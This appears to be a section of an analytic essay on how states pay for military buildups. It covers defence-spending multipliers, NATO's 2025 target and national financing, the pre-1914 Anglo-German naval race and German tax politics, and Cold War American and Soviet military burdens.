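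This only works while there is spare capacity. During the Second World War the American economy grew enormously, but the government banned the sale of new cars, rationed many other goods, and drafted a fifth of the labour force. Ilzetzki cites research that found a substantial fall in private consumption, though he warns against drawing too much from such an unusual period. Studies that include both world wars put the American multiplier at about two-thirds, which means households and firms gave up about a dollar for every three the government spent.

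Economists disagree about poorer countries, where most booms take place. In an earlier study of 44 countries, Ilzetzki and two co-authors found multipliers close to zero in the developing ones, which would mean government spending displaced about as much private activity as it added. *The Macroeconomics of Defense Spending, Conflicts and Recovery* (Balima, Bebee and colleagues, 2026) reports larger multipliers in emerging and developing economies than in advanced ones over the whole post-war period, but smaller ones since the Cold War.

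Weapons bought abroad do less for the buyer's economy than weapons made at home, because the jobs and profits go elsewhere. To pay for them, the country eventually has to export more or consume less. Arms imports rise by 55 per cent within three years of the start of a typical military buildup, and according to Ilzetzki, nearly 80 per cent of European military procurement goes to suppliers outside the European Union.

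Even where military buildups raise consumption at first, they tend to reduce it later. In a model built at Ireland's central bank, Clancy and Lozej (2026) found in *Spending on the frontline* that higher defence spending permanently displaces private consumption, although total output rises. *Fiscal and macroeconomic impacts of defence spending*, an OECD working paper by Conigrave and Shin (2026), gives one reason for the delay. Many governments are borrowing to fund the first phase of rearmament and will later have to raise taxes or cut spending, particularly if military budgets stay high. Higher interest rates could also undo some of the early boost.

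Data on individual firms show how this might happen. The IMF economists examined more than 4.6 million private companies in 41 countries between 1995 and 2023. During booms in which public debt did not rise, firms' investment depended less than usual on the cash they had earned, which suggests that strong demand made new projects easier to finance. When debt did rise, investment depended more on that cash, a sign that credit had become harder to get. Firms that cannot borrow build fewer factories, which leaves households with less to consume in later years.

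Military research could offset some of this loss. Ilzetzki estimates that temporarily raising military spending by 1 per cent of GDP could increase long-run productivity by a quarter of a per cent. If the increase in spending lasted one year, the extra output would add up to the extra spending after about four years, though the government would collect only part of that output in taxes.

Growth rates are a poor test of whether Europe gained from spending less on arms, because a country can spend the savings on pensions and hospitals, which make people better off without making the economy grow faster. Military spending in the European Union fell from 5 per cent of GDP in the 1960s to below 1.5 per cent before the Covid pandemic, but annual growth also fell, from more than 4 to about 2 per cent. Ilzetzki takes this as a sign that other forces matter more for growth.

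### Paying for rearmament in 2025 and 2026

World military spending reached $2,887 billion in 2025, the highest figure SIPRI has recorded and equal to 2.5 per cent of world GDP. Spending had risen by 41 per cent in real terms over the decade. US spending fell by 7.5 per cent in 2025, mainly because Washington approved no new military aid for Ukraine through the defence budget, but spending in the rest of the world rose by 9.2 per cent.

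In June 2025, NATO members agreed to raise their defence and related spending to 5 per cent of GDP by 2035. At least 3.5 points should go to the armed forces, and the remaining 1.5 can go to related purposes such as protecting infrastructure. Balima and colleagues note that the increase is about the size of a typical boom in military spending. But NATO intends this one to last, whereas almost half of past booms were temporary, so its members will find it harder to rely on borrowing. In 2025, Poland and Latvia were the only European members that spent more than 3.5 per cent of GDP on their armed forces.

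Some of the promised increase may involve no sacrifice. NATO has given little guidance on what counts towards the 1.5 points, and SIPRI warns that governments could relabel civilian projects as military ones. Italy reportedly tried to count a bridge to Sicily. A country that meets its target with such projects gives up less consumption than if it spent the full amount on its military, but it also gets fewer weapons.

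SIPRI's figures for four European countries show how differently governments cover the cost.

| Country | Burden in 2016 | Burden in 2025 | Important source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1.1% | 2.3% | Borrowing |
| Britain | 2.0% | 2.4% | Cuts to overseas aid |
| Russia | 5.4% | 7.5% | Lower civilian social spending |
| Ukraine | 3.7% | 40% | Foreign loans and grants |

In 2025 Germany exempted military spending above 1 per cent of GDP from its debt brake, which legally limits the deficit to 0.35 per cent of GDP. At its 2025 level of military spending, the government can borrow 1.3 per cent of GDP a year outside the limit. This will rise to 2.5 per cent if it reaches its goal of spending 3.5 per cent of GDP on the military in 2029. The government changed the rule because it feared Russia and was unsure of American protection, not because Germany had become richer, as the economy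 had hardly grown. The government can now borrow the money, but it must still find the workers and materials to make the new weapons.

Britain has less room to borrow. It plans to raise military spending to 2.5 per cent of GDP by 2027, and made further cuts to overseas aid in 2025 to help pay for this. Aid is easier to cut because its recipients do not vote in British elections. Reaching Britain's ambition of 3 per cent in the early 2030s will be harder. SIPRI expects that this will probably require higher taxes or cuts to other programmes, and voters in many countries resist cuts to pensions and public services. Despite the government's plans, British military spending fell by 2 per cent in real terms in 2025.

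Russia devoted 20 per cent of its government spending to the military in 2025, the highest share SIPRI has recorded for the country. Since 2022, the civilian part of its social policy budget has shrunk steadily while the military-related part has grown. Partly because of cost, Russia has also turned to large numbers of cheap weapons, especially drones, which make up for some of the aircraft and armoured vehicles it has lost. A tight budget can therefore change the kind of weapons a state builds without stopping the buildup.

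Ukraine spends a larger share of its economy on war than it could sustain alone. Its partners provided $52.2 billion for its state budget in 2025, equal to 62 per cent of its military spending and about a quarter of its GDP. The largest part was $37.9 billion in loans that Ukraine does not have to service, because lenders plan to recover the money from interest on frozen Russian assets.

The clearest dispute over whether to spend on defence or civilian needs is in the United States. President Trump's budget proposal for 2027 asks for $1.5 trillion for defence, equal to just under 5 per cent of American GDP in 2025. Angry Bear's *spending on the military and spending on social programs* (2026), quoting the economics site EconoFact, gives the increase as 44 per cent, while Econlife (2026), citing the *Washington Post*, gives it as 42.2 per cent. The proposal would also cut non-defence programmes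 by about 10 per cent, but make no structural changes to Social Security and Medicare, the large federal programmes for retired people.

These cuts would pay for very little of the buildup. Either estimate implies an increase of roughly $450 billion. Econlife lists a cut of 19 per cent at the Department of Agriculture, which saves $4.9 billion, and one of 52 per cent at the Environmental Protection Agency, which saves $4.6 billion. Together they would cover about 2 per cent of the increase. Even if a government closed agencies of that size, it would have to find most of the money elsewhere.

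The defence budget analyst Steven Kosiak had foreseen this problem in a paper for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint (Kosiak 2025). He saw essentially no chance that higher taxes would pay for a new American buildup. He also found it hard to imagine large enough spending cuts, because an ageing population raises the cost of pensions and health care. The remaining option is to borrow. The proposal still needs approval from Congress, whose members would have to defend the cuts to their voters.

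### What faster growth would do to the budget

Suppose a government spends 40 per cent of GDP, of which 2 points go to the military and 38 to civilian programmes. Over ten years it raises the military burden to 5 per cent, without raising its total share of GDP, so civilian programmes fall to 35 per cent. If GDP per head grows at a rate *g*, civilian spending per head ends up no lower than before when

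35 · (1 + *g*)^10 ≥ 38

This requires growth of about 0.8 per cent per head a year. If the population also grows by 0.5 per cent a year, total GDP must grow by about 1.3 per cent. On a broader measure that includes all civilian output, private and public, the share falls only from 98 to 95 per cent, and growth of 0.3 per cent per head is enough.

Much of Europe is close to this threshold. In April 2026 the IMF forecast that the euro area would grow by 1.1 per cent that year. Ageing raises the threshold. If growing numbers of pensioners and patients raise the cost of providing the same services by 1 per cent per head each year, growth per head has to reach 1.8 per cent.

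The table shows the same budget at four rates of growth. All figures are per head and compare spending after ten years with spending at the start. The last column assumes the government freezes civilian spending per head and gives the military all the extra revenue.

| Annual growth per head | Civilian spending with a 5% burden | Military spending with a 5% burden | Military spending if civilian spending is frozen |
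|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.92 times | 2.5 times | unchanged |
| 0.8% | 1.0 times | 2.7 times | 2.7 times |
| 3% | 1.2 times | 3.4 times | 7.9 times |
| 30% | 12.7 times | 34 times | 257 times |

After ten years of 30 per cent growth, a government could multiply its military spending by 257, to 37 per cent of GDP, without cutting any service below its old level or taking a larger share of anyone's income. At every growth rate, however, raising military spending from 2 to 5 per cent of GDP leaves civilian programmes with 8 per cent less than they would have had without the buildup. After the same ten years of growth, those 3 points of GDP would be worth 41 per cent of the original economy.

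Fast growth would also make old debts easier to carry. If a government owed 100 per cent of GDP at a fixed interest rate of 4 per cent and borrowed only to cover the interest, ten years of 30 per cent annual growth would shrink the debt to 11 per cent of GDP. New debts might not shrink as much, because investors who could earn high returns on machines would demand higher interest from governments. If the interest rate matched the growth rate, existing debt would stay constant as a share of GDP, and any further borrowing for weapons would add to it in full.

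The calculation also assumes that tax revenue keeps up with the economy. Most governments depend heavily on taxes on wages and on what people buy with them, and automation could move income from workers to the owners of machines. If revenue fell from 40 to 30 per cent of GDP over the ten years, military spending of 5 per cent of GDP would leave 25 per cent for civilian programmes. GDP per head would then have to grow by 4.3 per cent a year, instead of 0.8, to avoid cuts to those programmes.

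## Military spending by rising powers before 1939

Between the 1870s and 1913, Germany's economy nearly tripled, Japan's quadrupled and America's grew more than fivefold. This growth was only about 2 to 4 per cent a year, far slower than forecasts for an automated economy, but over four decades it let these states afford much larger forces. Their budgets show how much more they chose to spend on those forces, and whether wealth or fear of other states did more to make them arm.

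### Growth, ambition and fear in five great powers

*Military Expenditures and Economic Growth* (Castillo, Lowell and colleagues, 2001), a study for RAND, examines Germany, France, Russia, Japan and the United States from 1870 to 1939. It leaves out Britain, which had industrialised long before the others, and Italy and Austria-Hungary, which were much weaker. The table below uses the study's figures, which are in 1982 dollars. It omits Russia because the study had no broad measure of Russian output.

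| State | Years | Output multiplied by | Military spending multiplied by | Military burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1872–1913 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 2.4% to 3.5% |
| Germany | 1872–1913 | 2.7 | 6 | 1.4% to 3.2% |
| Japan | 1891–1913 | 1.8 | 4 | 1.9% to 4% |
| United States | 1891–1913 | 2.2 | 3 | 0.5% to 0.7% |

These figures imply income elasticities of about 1.4 to 2.3, higher than most estimates for modern states. But these estimates depend heavily on the starting year. Germany's military spending was unusually low as a share of output in 1872, then stayed between 2 and 3 per cent for most of the period, while France's was usually between 3 and 4. Castillo and colleagues conclude that France, Germany and the United States did not devote a dramatically larger share of output to their forces in peacetime as they industrialised. Japan's share, however, more than doubled.

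Military spending also rose in steps, while the economies grew more steadily. France held its military budget at about $2.5 billion for most of the 1880s, but raised it from $2.8 billion to $3.6 billion between 1910 and 1913, as it grew more afraid of Germany. Japan's military budget rose from $242 million in 1891 to $862 million in 1897, largely because of a war with China.

Castillo and colleagues tested the effects of growth and threat with a regression for each country:

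*m*(*t*) = *c* + *b*₁ · *m*(*t* − 1) + *b*₂ · *output*(*t* − 1) + *b*₃ · *growth*(*t* − 1) + *b*₄ · *threat*(*t* − 1)

Here *m* is military spending in a given year and *threat* is the number of people in rival states' armed forces. If wealth led states to arm, *b*₂ or *b*₃ should be positive. If fear did, *b*₄ should be positive. Neither pattern held across the five countries. Output had a significant positive effect only in Russia, where iron and steel production was the proxy for output. The threat measure had a positive effect in France but a negative one in Russia, which would mean Russia spent less when its rivals had more troops. When rivals' spending replaced their troop numbers in the model, higher German spending was associated with higher French spending, but higher Japanese spending was associated with lower American spending. For most countries, the best predictor of military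 spending was the previous year's spending.

These results are weak evidence against either explanation, because the data have many gaps and counts of foreign soldiers do not measure changes in how their government intends to use them.

Castillo and colleagues therefore used historical case studies to compare three explanations. The ambition hypothesis is that growth gives a government more to tax and leads it to pursue larger aims abroad. The fear hypothesis is that states arm because other states look more dangerous. The legitimacy hypothesis is that governments in trouble at home arm and pursue aggressive foreign policies to win support. Only the ambition hypothesis implies that growth alone is enough to raise the military burden.

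| State | 1870–1890 | 1891–1913 | 1919–1939 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Ambition | Fear | Fear |
| Germany | Fear | Ambition, fear, legitimacy | Ambition, fear |
| Japan | Fear | Ambition, fear | Ambition, fear, legitimacy |
| Russia | Ambition | Ambition, fear | Fear |
| United States | Ambition | Ambition, fear | Fear |

France armed in the 1870s and 1880s while it was acquiring colonies in Africa. Later it armed because Germany's economy and population were outgrowing its own. Germany under Chancellor Otto von Bismarck mainly wanted to keep what it had won from France in 1871. His successors sought colonies and a large navy, and hoped success abroad would weaken demands for reform at home. They also faced an alliance between France and Russia.

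Japan's leaders modernised their army because they feared that Western powers would treat their country as they had treated China. Later, its growing economy's need for iron, oil and food pushed Japan towards conquest. Russia expanded at the expense of weaker neighbours until Japan defeated it in 1905, and then armed against Germany. The United States began to build a modern navy in 1885 and took the Philippines and Puerto Rico from Spain in 1898, but its peacetime military spending averaged less than 1 per cent of national output.

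Fear appears in 12 of the 15 cases, ambition in nine and legitimacy in two. Castillo and colleagues conclude that economic growth often accompanies faster increases in military spending but does not automatically cause them, and that perceived threats may be the most important cause.

So few cases cannot separate the effects of growth and threat with much confidence, because one state's growth can threaten another. The fear hypothesis treats a rival's economic output as part of what makes it frightening, so both hypotheses predict that neighbours will arm when they industrialise together. Castillo and colleagues cite a model of the Anglo-German naval race in which rapid German growth frightened Britain into devoting more resources to defence.

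Some of the classifications are also debatable. Castillo and colleagues treat Japan's shortage of raw materials as a source of fear, although economic growth created much of the need for those materials. They list fear as a motive for the United States between 1891 and 1913, but they also say the country faced few threats until 1917. They also chose all five states for their rapid industrialisation, so there is no stagnant great power for comparison.

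The most informative cases are states that had growth without much threat, or threat without much growth. Before 1914, the United States had the largest of the five economies, no strong neighbour and the lowest military burden. In the 1930s, France had a strong neighbour and a shrinking economy. Its national income in 1938 was 18 per cent below its 1929 level, but its military spending had risen by more than half since Hitler took power in 1933, and its burden had reached almost 8 per cent. American military spending also nearly doubled between 1934 and 1939, although output did not regain its 1929 level until the end of that period. These cases suggest that threat can raise military spending without growth, and that a rich state may not arm heavily if it feels safe. They do not show how much more a threatened state spends when its economy is also growing.

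Eloranta (2007), in *From the great illusion to the Great War*, studied sixteen countries from 1870 to 1913 and found that their military spending responded to threats from perceived enemies and to the spending of potential allies. Britain and the United States were reluctant to spend heavily on their forces, which encouraged other states to spend more.

### The naval race between Britain and Germany

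Fear and ambition can also reinforce each other when one state arms to gain influence and another arms to protect itself. According to an article in Military Strategy Magazine, leaders before 1914 saw arms buildups as opportunities as well as threats, and used them to intimidate or outmanoeuvre their rivals. Germany built its battle fleet to do this to Britain.

Laws passed in 1898 and 1900 set Germany on course for a fleet with two capital ships, the largest and most heavily armed warships, for every three of Britain's. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who devised the plan, thought this would be enough to deter Britain from war and make it accept Germany as an equal world power (1914-1918-online, *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, 2015).

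Germany and Britain both had growing economies to draw on as they competed. According to the RAND study, Germany's economy grew by about 2.4 per cent a year between 1872 and 1913. Skold (2023), in *The Race with No Finish Line*, puts British growth at 1.9 per cent a year between 1875 and 1913.

In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so powerful that it made older ones largely obsolete, and both Britain and Germany had to replace their best ships. Germany planned to build three large ships a year under a 1906 law and four under a 1908 law. Britain responded with a large building programme, and its naval spending rose quickly from 1909, according to figures in the Churchill Archives Centre's *Exercise 4*.

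| Financial year | British naval spending | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 1907–08 | £31.3 million | |
| 1908–09 | £32.2 million | 3% |
| 1909–10 | £35.7 million | 11% |
| 1910–11 | £40.4 million | 13% |
| 1911–12 | £44.4 million | 10% |
| 1912–13 | £45.1 million | 2% |
| 1913–14 | £52.8 million | 17% |

The price of a battleship rose faster than the naval budget. HMS *Dreadnought* cost £1.85 million, while HMS *Queen Elizabeth*, which the navy planned in 1912, cost £4 million. The naval budget for 1907–08 would have bought about 17 ships at the *Dreadnought*'s price. The budget for 1913–14 was 69 per cent larger but would have bought only 13 at the *Queen Elizabeth*'s price. When rivals compete to build better ships, they can spend much more without ending up with larger fleets.

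Economic growth paid for only a small part of Britain's naval buildup. On Skold's figures, planned naval spending rose from £22.3 million in 1898 to £51.6 million in 1914, while the economy grew by about 1.6 per cent a year. If the navy had kept the same share of national output, its budget would have reached only about £29 million. More than three-quarters of the increase therefore came from giving the navy a larger share. Britain's total military spending rose from 2.2 per cent of national output in 1898 to 3.2 per cent in 1913.

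British naval spending was only partly a response to Germany. According to 1914-1918-online, British naval policy until well after 1906 also reflected possible confrontations with France and Russia and the need to protect a worldwide empire. German shipbuilding became a main concern only around 1908, shortly before the steepest increases in the table.

Britain paid for its navy partly by restraining other military spending. After the Boer War, the army's budget hardly grew between 1904 and 1914. Taxpayers also contributed more, as government revenue rose from an average of 5.8 per cent of national output in 1875–1898 to 7.2 per cent in 1898–1913. Public debt nevertheless fell from about 34 per cent of output in 1898 to 28 per cent in 1914. The economy grew more slowly during the naval race than before it. Skold thinks diverting money from private investment may have contributed, though he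 acknowledges that this is uncertain.

In 1909, Britain's Liberal government needed money for battleships and for the old-age pensions it had recently introduced. Its "People's Budget" raised taxes to pay for both, with wealthier people bearing much of the increase. The House of Lords, where landowners were powerful, rejected the budget and set off a constitutional crisis, but the budget became law the following year. Britain thus expanded its navy and its welfare state together, but better-off taxpayers gave up part of their income to fund them.

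When war broke out in 1914, Britain had 45 dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers in service or under construction, and Germany had 26. Germany thus had 58 per cent as many as Britain, short of Tirpitz's goal. Skold, who counts capital ships differently, puts the figure at 68 per cent, just enough to meet the goal. The German fleet did not deter Britain from entering the war, and it spent most of the war in port.

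### German wealth and the power to tax it

By the early twentieth century, Germany had overtaken Britain as Europe's greatest industrial power, but it devoted less of its output to its forces. Skold puts German military spending at 2.3 per cent of national output in 1898 and 2.8 per cent in 1912. Britain's averaged 3.1 per cent between 1903 and 1913. The difference came partly from how the two governments raised money. A state's military burden is

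(government spending ÷ national income) × (military spending ÷ government spending)

A government can raise its military burden by taxing or borrowing more, or by cutting civilian programmes. Germany's federal government had fewer civilian programmes to cut, because member states such as Prussia and Bavaria provided many public services. According to Castillo and colleagues, 35 to 80 per cent of federal spending went to the military between 1875 and 1913.

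The same military buildup requires a proportionally larger tax increase in a country whose government spends less overall. Suppose two equally rich countries each spend 3 per cent of national income on the military and want to spend 4. The first country's government spends 10 per cent of national income in total, so it could fund the increase by cutting civilian programmes by a seventh or raising revenue by a tenth. The second's spends only 4 per cent in total, so it would have to abolish its civilian programmes or raise revenue by a quarter.

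Germany's federal government also found it hard to raise taxes. It relied mainly on customs duties and taxes on consumption, while the member states kept most income and property taxes. In 1909, the same year that Britain's Liberals proposed higher taxes on the rich, Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow proposed extending the federal inheritance tax to spouses and children. The Conservatives, many of whose supporters were landowners, joined the Catholic Centre Party to defeat the proposal in the federal parliament, and Bülow resigned. Parliament raised other taxes instead, mostly on consumption and business.

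The size of Germany's economy or the politics of taxation could explain the limit on its military spending. German critics of the naval programme stressed Britain's greater financial strength and wanted to prioritise the army again. Germany also needed large land forces against France and Russia, whereas Britain could rely mainly on its navy. Even with an economy as large as Britain's, Germany might have struggled to match the Royal Navy and defend itself on land.

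The historian Niall Ferguson argued in a 1994 article, which *Niall Ferguson on finance and the causes of the war* quotes at length, that tax politics limited Germany's military spending in peacetime. In his view, Germany had the economic potential for much stronger forces and many people wanted them, but Prussian Conservatives and defenders of the member states' rights limited federal revenue. Kaiser Wilhelm II claimed in December 1912 that Germans would make any sacrifice for the military. Ferguson disagreed, and thought conservatives were the hardest to persuade.

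The RAND study's figures support Ferguson's claim that the German economy could have supported more military spending. In 1913 France and Russia together spent about $8.3 billion on their forces, and Germany spent $4.8 billion. To match them, Germany would have needed a military burden of about 5.5 per cent. That is high for peacetime, but Japan's averaged 5 per cent between 1894 and 1936, excluding its war with Russia. The German economy could probably have sustained it, though matching Britain's navy as well would have cost considerably more. These comparisons are approximate because they depend on exchange rates and a single American price index.

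Germany's rearmament in 1913 is further evidence that politics had held spending down. The military burden rose from 2.8 to 3.7 per cent in one year as the government turned back towards the army, and the economy could not have changed enough in that time to explain the rise. An army law increased the number of active soldiers from about 650,000 to 780,000, and a one-off tax on wealth helped pay for the expansion. Germany's leaders had become more worried about the balance of power in Europe, and Ferguson notes signs that the Centre Party and the Social Democrats were becoming less opposed to military spending.

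Ferguson also argued that the earlier limits on spending helped cause the war. In May 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the head of the German general staff, said that Germany could not compete with Russia in manpower and that waiting would reduce its chances. Soon afterward he argued for fighting before Russia finished rearming in two or three years. Ferguson concluded that higher German military spending might have made war less likely in 1914. A budget limit that restrains one side more than the other does not necessarily keep the peace, because the side that expects to fall behind may prefer to fight early.

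This conclusion depends on how Germany's rivals would have reacted. Two weeks after the German army law of 1913, France extended its military service to three years. If France and Russia had matched an earlier German buildup as quickly, Germany might have spent much more without feeling any safer.

National wealth is therefore a poor guide to how much a state can spend on arms. A government that collects 10 per cent of a national income of 1,000 has 100 to spend, while one that collects 40 per cent of an income of 300 has 120. The second country is much poorer, but its government can afford more weapons. A government may also have to spend some of its revenue on other things, such as interest on its debt. *Ferguson's Law* (2025), a Hoover Institution working paper, argues that great powers become more vulnerable when this interest exceeds their defence spending, as it did in the United States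 in 2024.

Growth makes it easier for a government to pay for arms only if it can collect enough of the new wealth. The owners of automated factories might resist new taxes, but that resistance can weaken quickly in a crisis. Germany's parliament approved a wealth tax in 1913, four years after it had rejected a broader inheritance tax.

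## The Cold War and China's buildup

In the naval race before 1914, Britain paid for most of its extra ships by giving the navy a larger share of national output. In 1950, American officials proposed to pay for rearmament out of economic growth instead, so that living standards would not have to fall. China has since come closer to doing this than the United States did. The Soviet Union armed heavily for four decades with a much smaller economy than the United States had, and its citizens consumed far less than Americans did.

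### Keyserling's plan to pay for arms out of growth

President Harry Truman held down military budgets in the late 1940s to avoid large deficits. In the summer of 1949, his budget director proposed cutting the next military budget from $15 billion to $13 billion. According to *Domestic Politics, International Pressure, and Policy Change* (Fordham, 1997), Truman approved the cuts a week after announcing that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb.

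Truman's economic advisers disagreed about what the country could afford. Edwin Nourse, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers, thought that running large deficits when business activity was high was as risky as anything the country faced abroad. Leon Keyserling, another member, thought the economy could support much more military spending. Nourse resigned in November 1949 and Keyserling took over. A colleague recalled that when officials asked Keyserling how much they could spend on defence, he would answer, "I don't know, but you haven't reached it yet." *Guns and Butter* (Brune, 1989) describes how the administration gradually moved from Nourse's belief that it had to choose between guns and butter to Keyserling's belief that an expanding economy could provide both.

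Keyserling had already used the same argument for civilian programmes. In the *Leon H. Keyserling Oral History Interview, May 10, 1971* (Hess, 1971), he recalled telling Truman's circle that growth would make housing, social insurance and medical care easily affordable. One of his newspaper articles from the late 1940s was titled "A Three Hundred Billion Dollar Economy".

The same figure appears in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a secret policy paper of April 1950 that called for a rapid military buildup against the Soviet Union. EconoSpeak (2009) reports that Paul Nitze, the State Department official who led the drafting, later called Keyserling his principal adviser on its economic parts. The White House then asked Keyserling to judge whether the programme was affordable, so he was assessing an argument he had helped to make.

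Nitze and his colleagues put American gross national product (GNP), a measure close to GDP, at $250 billion, of which about 6.5 per cent went to defence. Nearly five million people were unemployed. With more of them at work, output could soon reach $300 billion, and the government could pay for the buildup by "siphoning off a part of the annual increment". If all other uses of output had stayed the same, the whole $50 billion increase could have gone to the military, raising defence spending from about $16 billion to $66 billion, or 22 per cent of GNP. According to the economist Robert Higgs (1988), the drafters envisaged a burden almost that large, perhaps 20 per cent.

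The plan's supporters expected civilians to make some sacrifices. NSC 68 recommended cutting other federal spending, if necessary by postponing "certain desirable programs". Fordham compared a White House aide's lists of legislative priorities from November 1949 and May 1950. National health insurance, a farm subsidy plan and the repeal of a law restricting trade unions were on the first list but missing from the second. He thinks Truman's staff dropped them because they could not get both rearmament and social reform through Congress. If he is right, civilians lost something to the buildup before it began, for political reasons that economic growth could not remove.

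Keyserling became more cautious as the plans grew. According to Lay's *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Executive Secretary of the National Security Council* (1950), Keyserling told a meeting that August that his council might have to revise its view of the domestic impact if the programmes became much larger. That December, he and his colleagues wrote in the Council of Economic Advisers' *The Economics of National Defense* (1950) that rearmament would leave a smaller proportion of resources for everything else.

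### What the Korean War buildup cost

North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950. Truman's proposed military budget of $13 billion for the coming year eventually grew to $58 billion, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, a book about Nitze, the war led Truman to approve the new policy. Fordham argues that Truman had already accepted rearmament in the spring, after officials who favoured small budgets lost influence. Truman's staff were already planning a speech on it. But most of Congress wanted further cuts, and the political scientist Samuel Huntington guessed that without the war, military spending would have risen by about 20 per cent instead of 200 per cent. On either account, Truman did not decide to rearm because the country could suddenly afford more.

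Higgs estimates that military purchases rose during the buildup from $59.8 billion in 1950 to $189.2 billion in 1953, in 1982 prices. Their share of GNP rose from 5.0 to 13.2 per cent, while the share of private purchases, which include household consumption and business investment, fell from 86.5 to 77.7 per cent.

By these figures, GNP grew by about a fifth in three years, and the military took more than half of the increase. Private purchases still grew by about 8 per cent, or perhaps 3 per cent per person, although they fell in 1952. If they had kept their old share of output, they would have been about 10 per cent higher in 1953. Keyserling was right that the country could rearm without becoming poorer than before, though it did have to give something up, as Nourse had said.

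In an April 1953 speech, President Dwight Eisenhower called every gun and warship a theft from people who were hungry and cold, and said that a single destroyer cost as much as new homes for more than 8,000 people. His military policy, the New Look, relied on nuclear weapons partly because they were cheaper than large armies. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, he rejected a committee's proposal for a large buildup, partly because he feared taxpayers would refuse to pay for it.

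Eisenhower limited the military budget, but even at its lowest under him, in 1955, it was 2.4 times as large as in 1950. His concern about cost also encouraged a nuclear buildup. The American stockpile grew from about 1,200 warheads in 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1960, while total military spending fell. This gives some support to Gubrud's fear that cheap weapons would lead to large arsenals.

### Who paid for American arms

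Higgs examined three American buildups, in 1950–53, 1965–68 and 1978–87. He divided GNP into military purchases, other government purchases, and private purchases. From 1948 to 1986, a rise of one percentage point in the military share went with a fall of almost exactly one point in the private share. The share of other government purchases did not systematically fall. During the last buildup, under Presidents Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan, the military share rose by 1.8 points and the private share fell by 1.7.

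Higgs concludes that the private sector bore the full cost, but his categories make it hard to tell what households gave up. Pensions and other payments to individuals do not count as government purchases, so if a government cut pensions to buy missiles, the loss would appear as lower private consumption. Private purchases also include exports minus imports. The large US trade deficits of the mid-1980s therefore lowered the private share without necessarily lowering what Americans bought, because foreign lenders in effect financed part of that spending.

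Borrowing postponed some of the cost of the Reagan buildup. The federal deficit reached 4.9 per cent of GNP in 1986. Between 1980 and 1987, interest payments rose from 1.9 to 3.1 per cent of GNP, almost as large an increase as the 1.3-point rise in military spending's share of GNP. Tax cuts and high interest rates also contributed to the deficit and the interest payments. During the Korean War, by contrast, the government raised taxes, and deficits increased only slightly.

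Over the whole Cold War, growth made American arms easier to afford. From 1948 to 1989, GNP grew by about 3.1 per cent a year and military spending by 1.9 per cent. In 1987 the United States spent a third more on its military than at the peak of the Korean War, but this took only about half as large a share of GNP.

Some Americans gained from this spending. Kuziemko, Onorato and Naidu found that military orders raised manufacturing employment, reduced inequality and increased voters' support for hawkish foreign policy. They attribute about a quarter of the decline in manufacturing employment between the 1950s and 1990s to falling defence production. Arms workers could therefore have good reason to oppose cuts, even though the spending left less for others.

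### Did Americans consume more during the Second World War?

Keyserling's Council of Economic Advisers cited the Second World War as evidence that the country could afford rearmament. The council noted that the military took more than 40 per cent of output at the war's peak, yet the country emerged with a more productive economy than before. Official figures also showed that total household consumption rose by about 16 per cent between 1939 and 1944.

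Higgs's *Wartime Prosperity?* (1992) disputes the common belief that Americans prospered during World War II. Economists calculate real consumption by dividing consumer spending by a price index. Wartime price controls kept official prices down, but many goods got worse or disappeared, and people paid more on the black market or spent hours searching for rationed items. If the true cost of goods rose more than the official index did, the official figures overstate consumption.

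Higgs recalculated consumption with a price index by the economists Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz. On this measure, consumption per person fell 6 per cent between 1941 and 1943 and was still below its 1941 level in 1945. It rose 18 per cent in 1946, when the government removed most controls. The index covers prices in the whole economy, including weapons, so it is only a rough guide to what households paid. Higgs thinks it understates the rise in consumer prices. A VoxEU column supports his conclusion and adds that people also worked longer for what they got. The average manufacturing week rose from 38 hours in 1940 to 45 in 1944.

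The timing of the growth in consumption matters more for Keyserling's argument than the exact figures, because it came while the country was still recovering from the Depression and had idle workers and factories. Research cited by VoxEU put the multiplier for government spending at 1.8 between early 1939 and mid-1942, but at only 0.88 once manufacturing reached capacity in the second half of 1941. In 1950 the United States again had unemployed workers, though far fewer than in the Depression. Once an economy has put its idle workers and factories to use, it depends on ordinary growth to produce more arms without cutting consumption.

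### The Soviet military burden

According to the figures in NSC 68, the Soviet economy was about a quarter the size of the American one in 1949. It devoted 13.8 per cent of its resources to defence and 61 per cent to consumption, while the United States devoted about 80 per cent to consumption. Adjusted for population, these figures imply that the average American consumed six to seven times as much as the average Soviet citizen. The true gap is uncertain because prices in the two countries differed so much, but it was certainly large.

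Nitze and his colleagues thought the Soviet Union was already close to its limit. They estimated that it devoted nearly 40 per cent of its resources to defence and investment together and could raise this to only about 50 per cent in an emergency. Yet it kept arming for another four decades. By the mid-1980s it had about 40,000 nuclear warheads, more than the United States ever had. Its economy had grown considerably by then but was still much smaller than the American economy.

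Nobody knows exactly how large the Soviet military burden was. Published defence budgets in the 1980s came to about 20 billion roubles a year, or 2 to 3 per cent of output, a figure few foreign analysts believed. In 1989 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced a figure of 77 billion roubles, and the next year he spoke of 18 per cent of national income. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimated the burden at 6 to 8 per cent of GNP until 1976, then raised its estimate to 11 to 13 per cent, and later to between 15 and 17 per cent for the 1980s. Some of its critics thought the true figure was 25 per cent or more.

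Part of the disagreement was about prices. The CIA counted Soviet weapons and troops and then estimated what each would cost. It revised its estimates in 1976 because it had learned that Soviet factories needed far more resources to make weapons than it had assumed, not because it had discovered twice as many tanks or missiles. Soviet forces were no more threatening than before, but Soviet citizens were giving up much more for them than the CIA had thought.

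Analysts also disagreed about whether to count items such as military space programmes, aid to allies, and factories that the state kept in reserve for wartime as military spending. The size of the economy was uncertain too. If military spending was 15 per cent of estimated output, but true output was only two-thirds of the estimate, the true share was 22.5 per cent.

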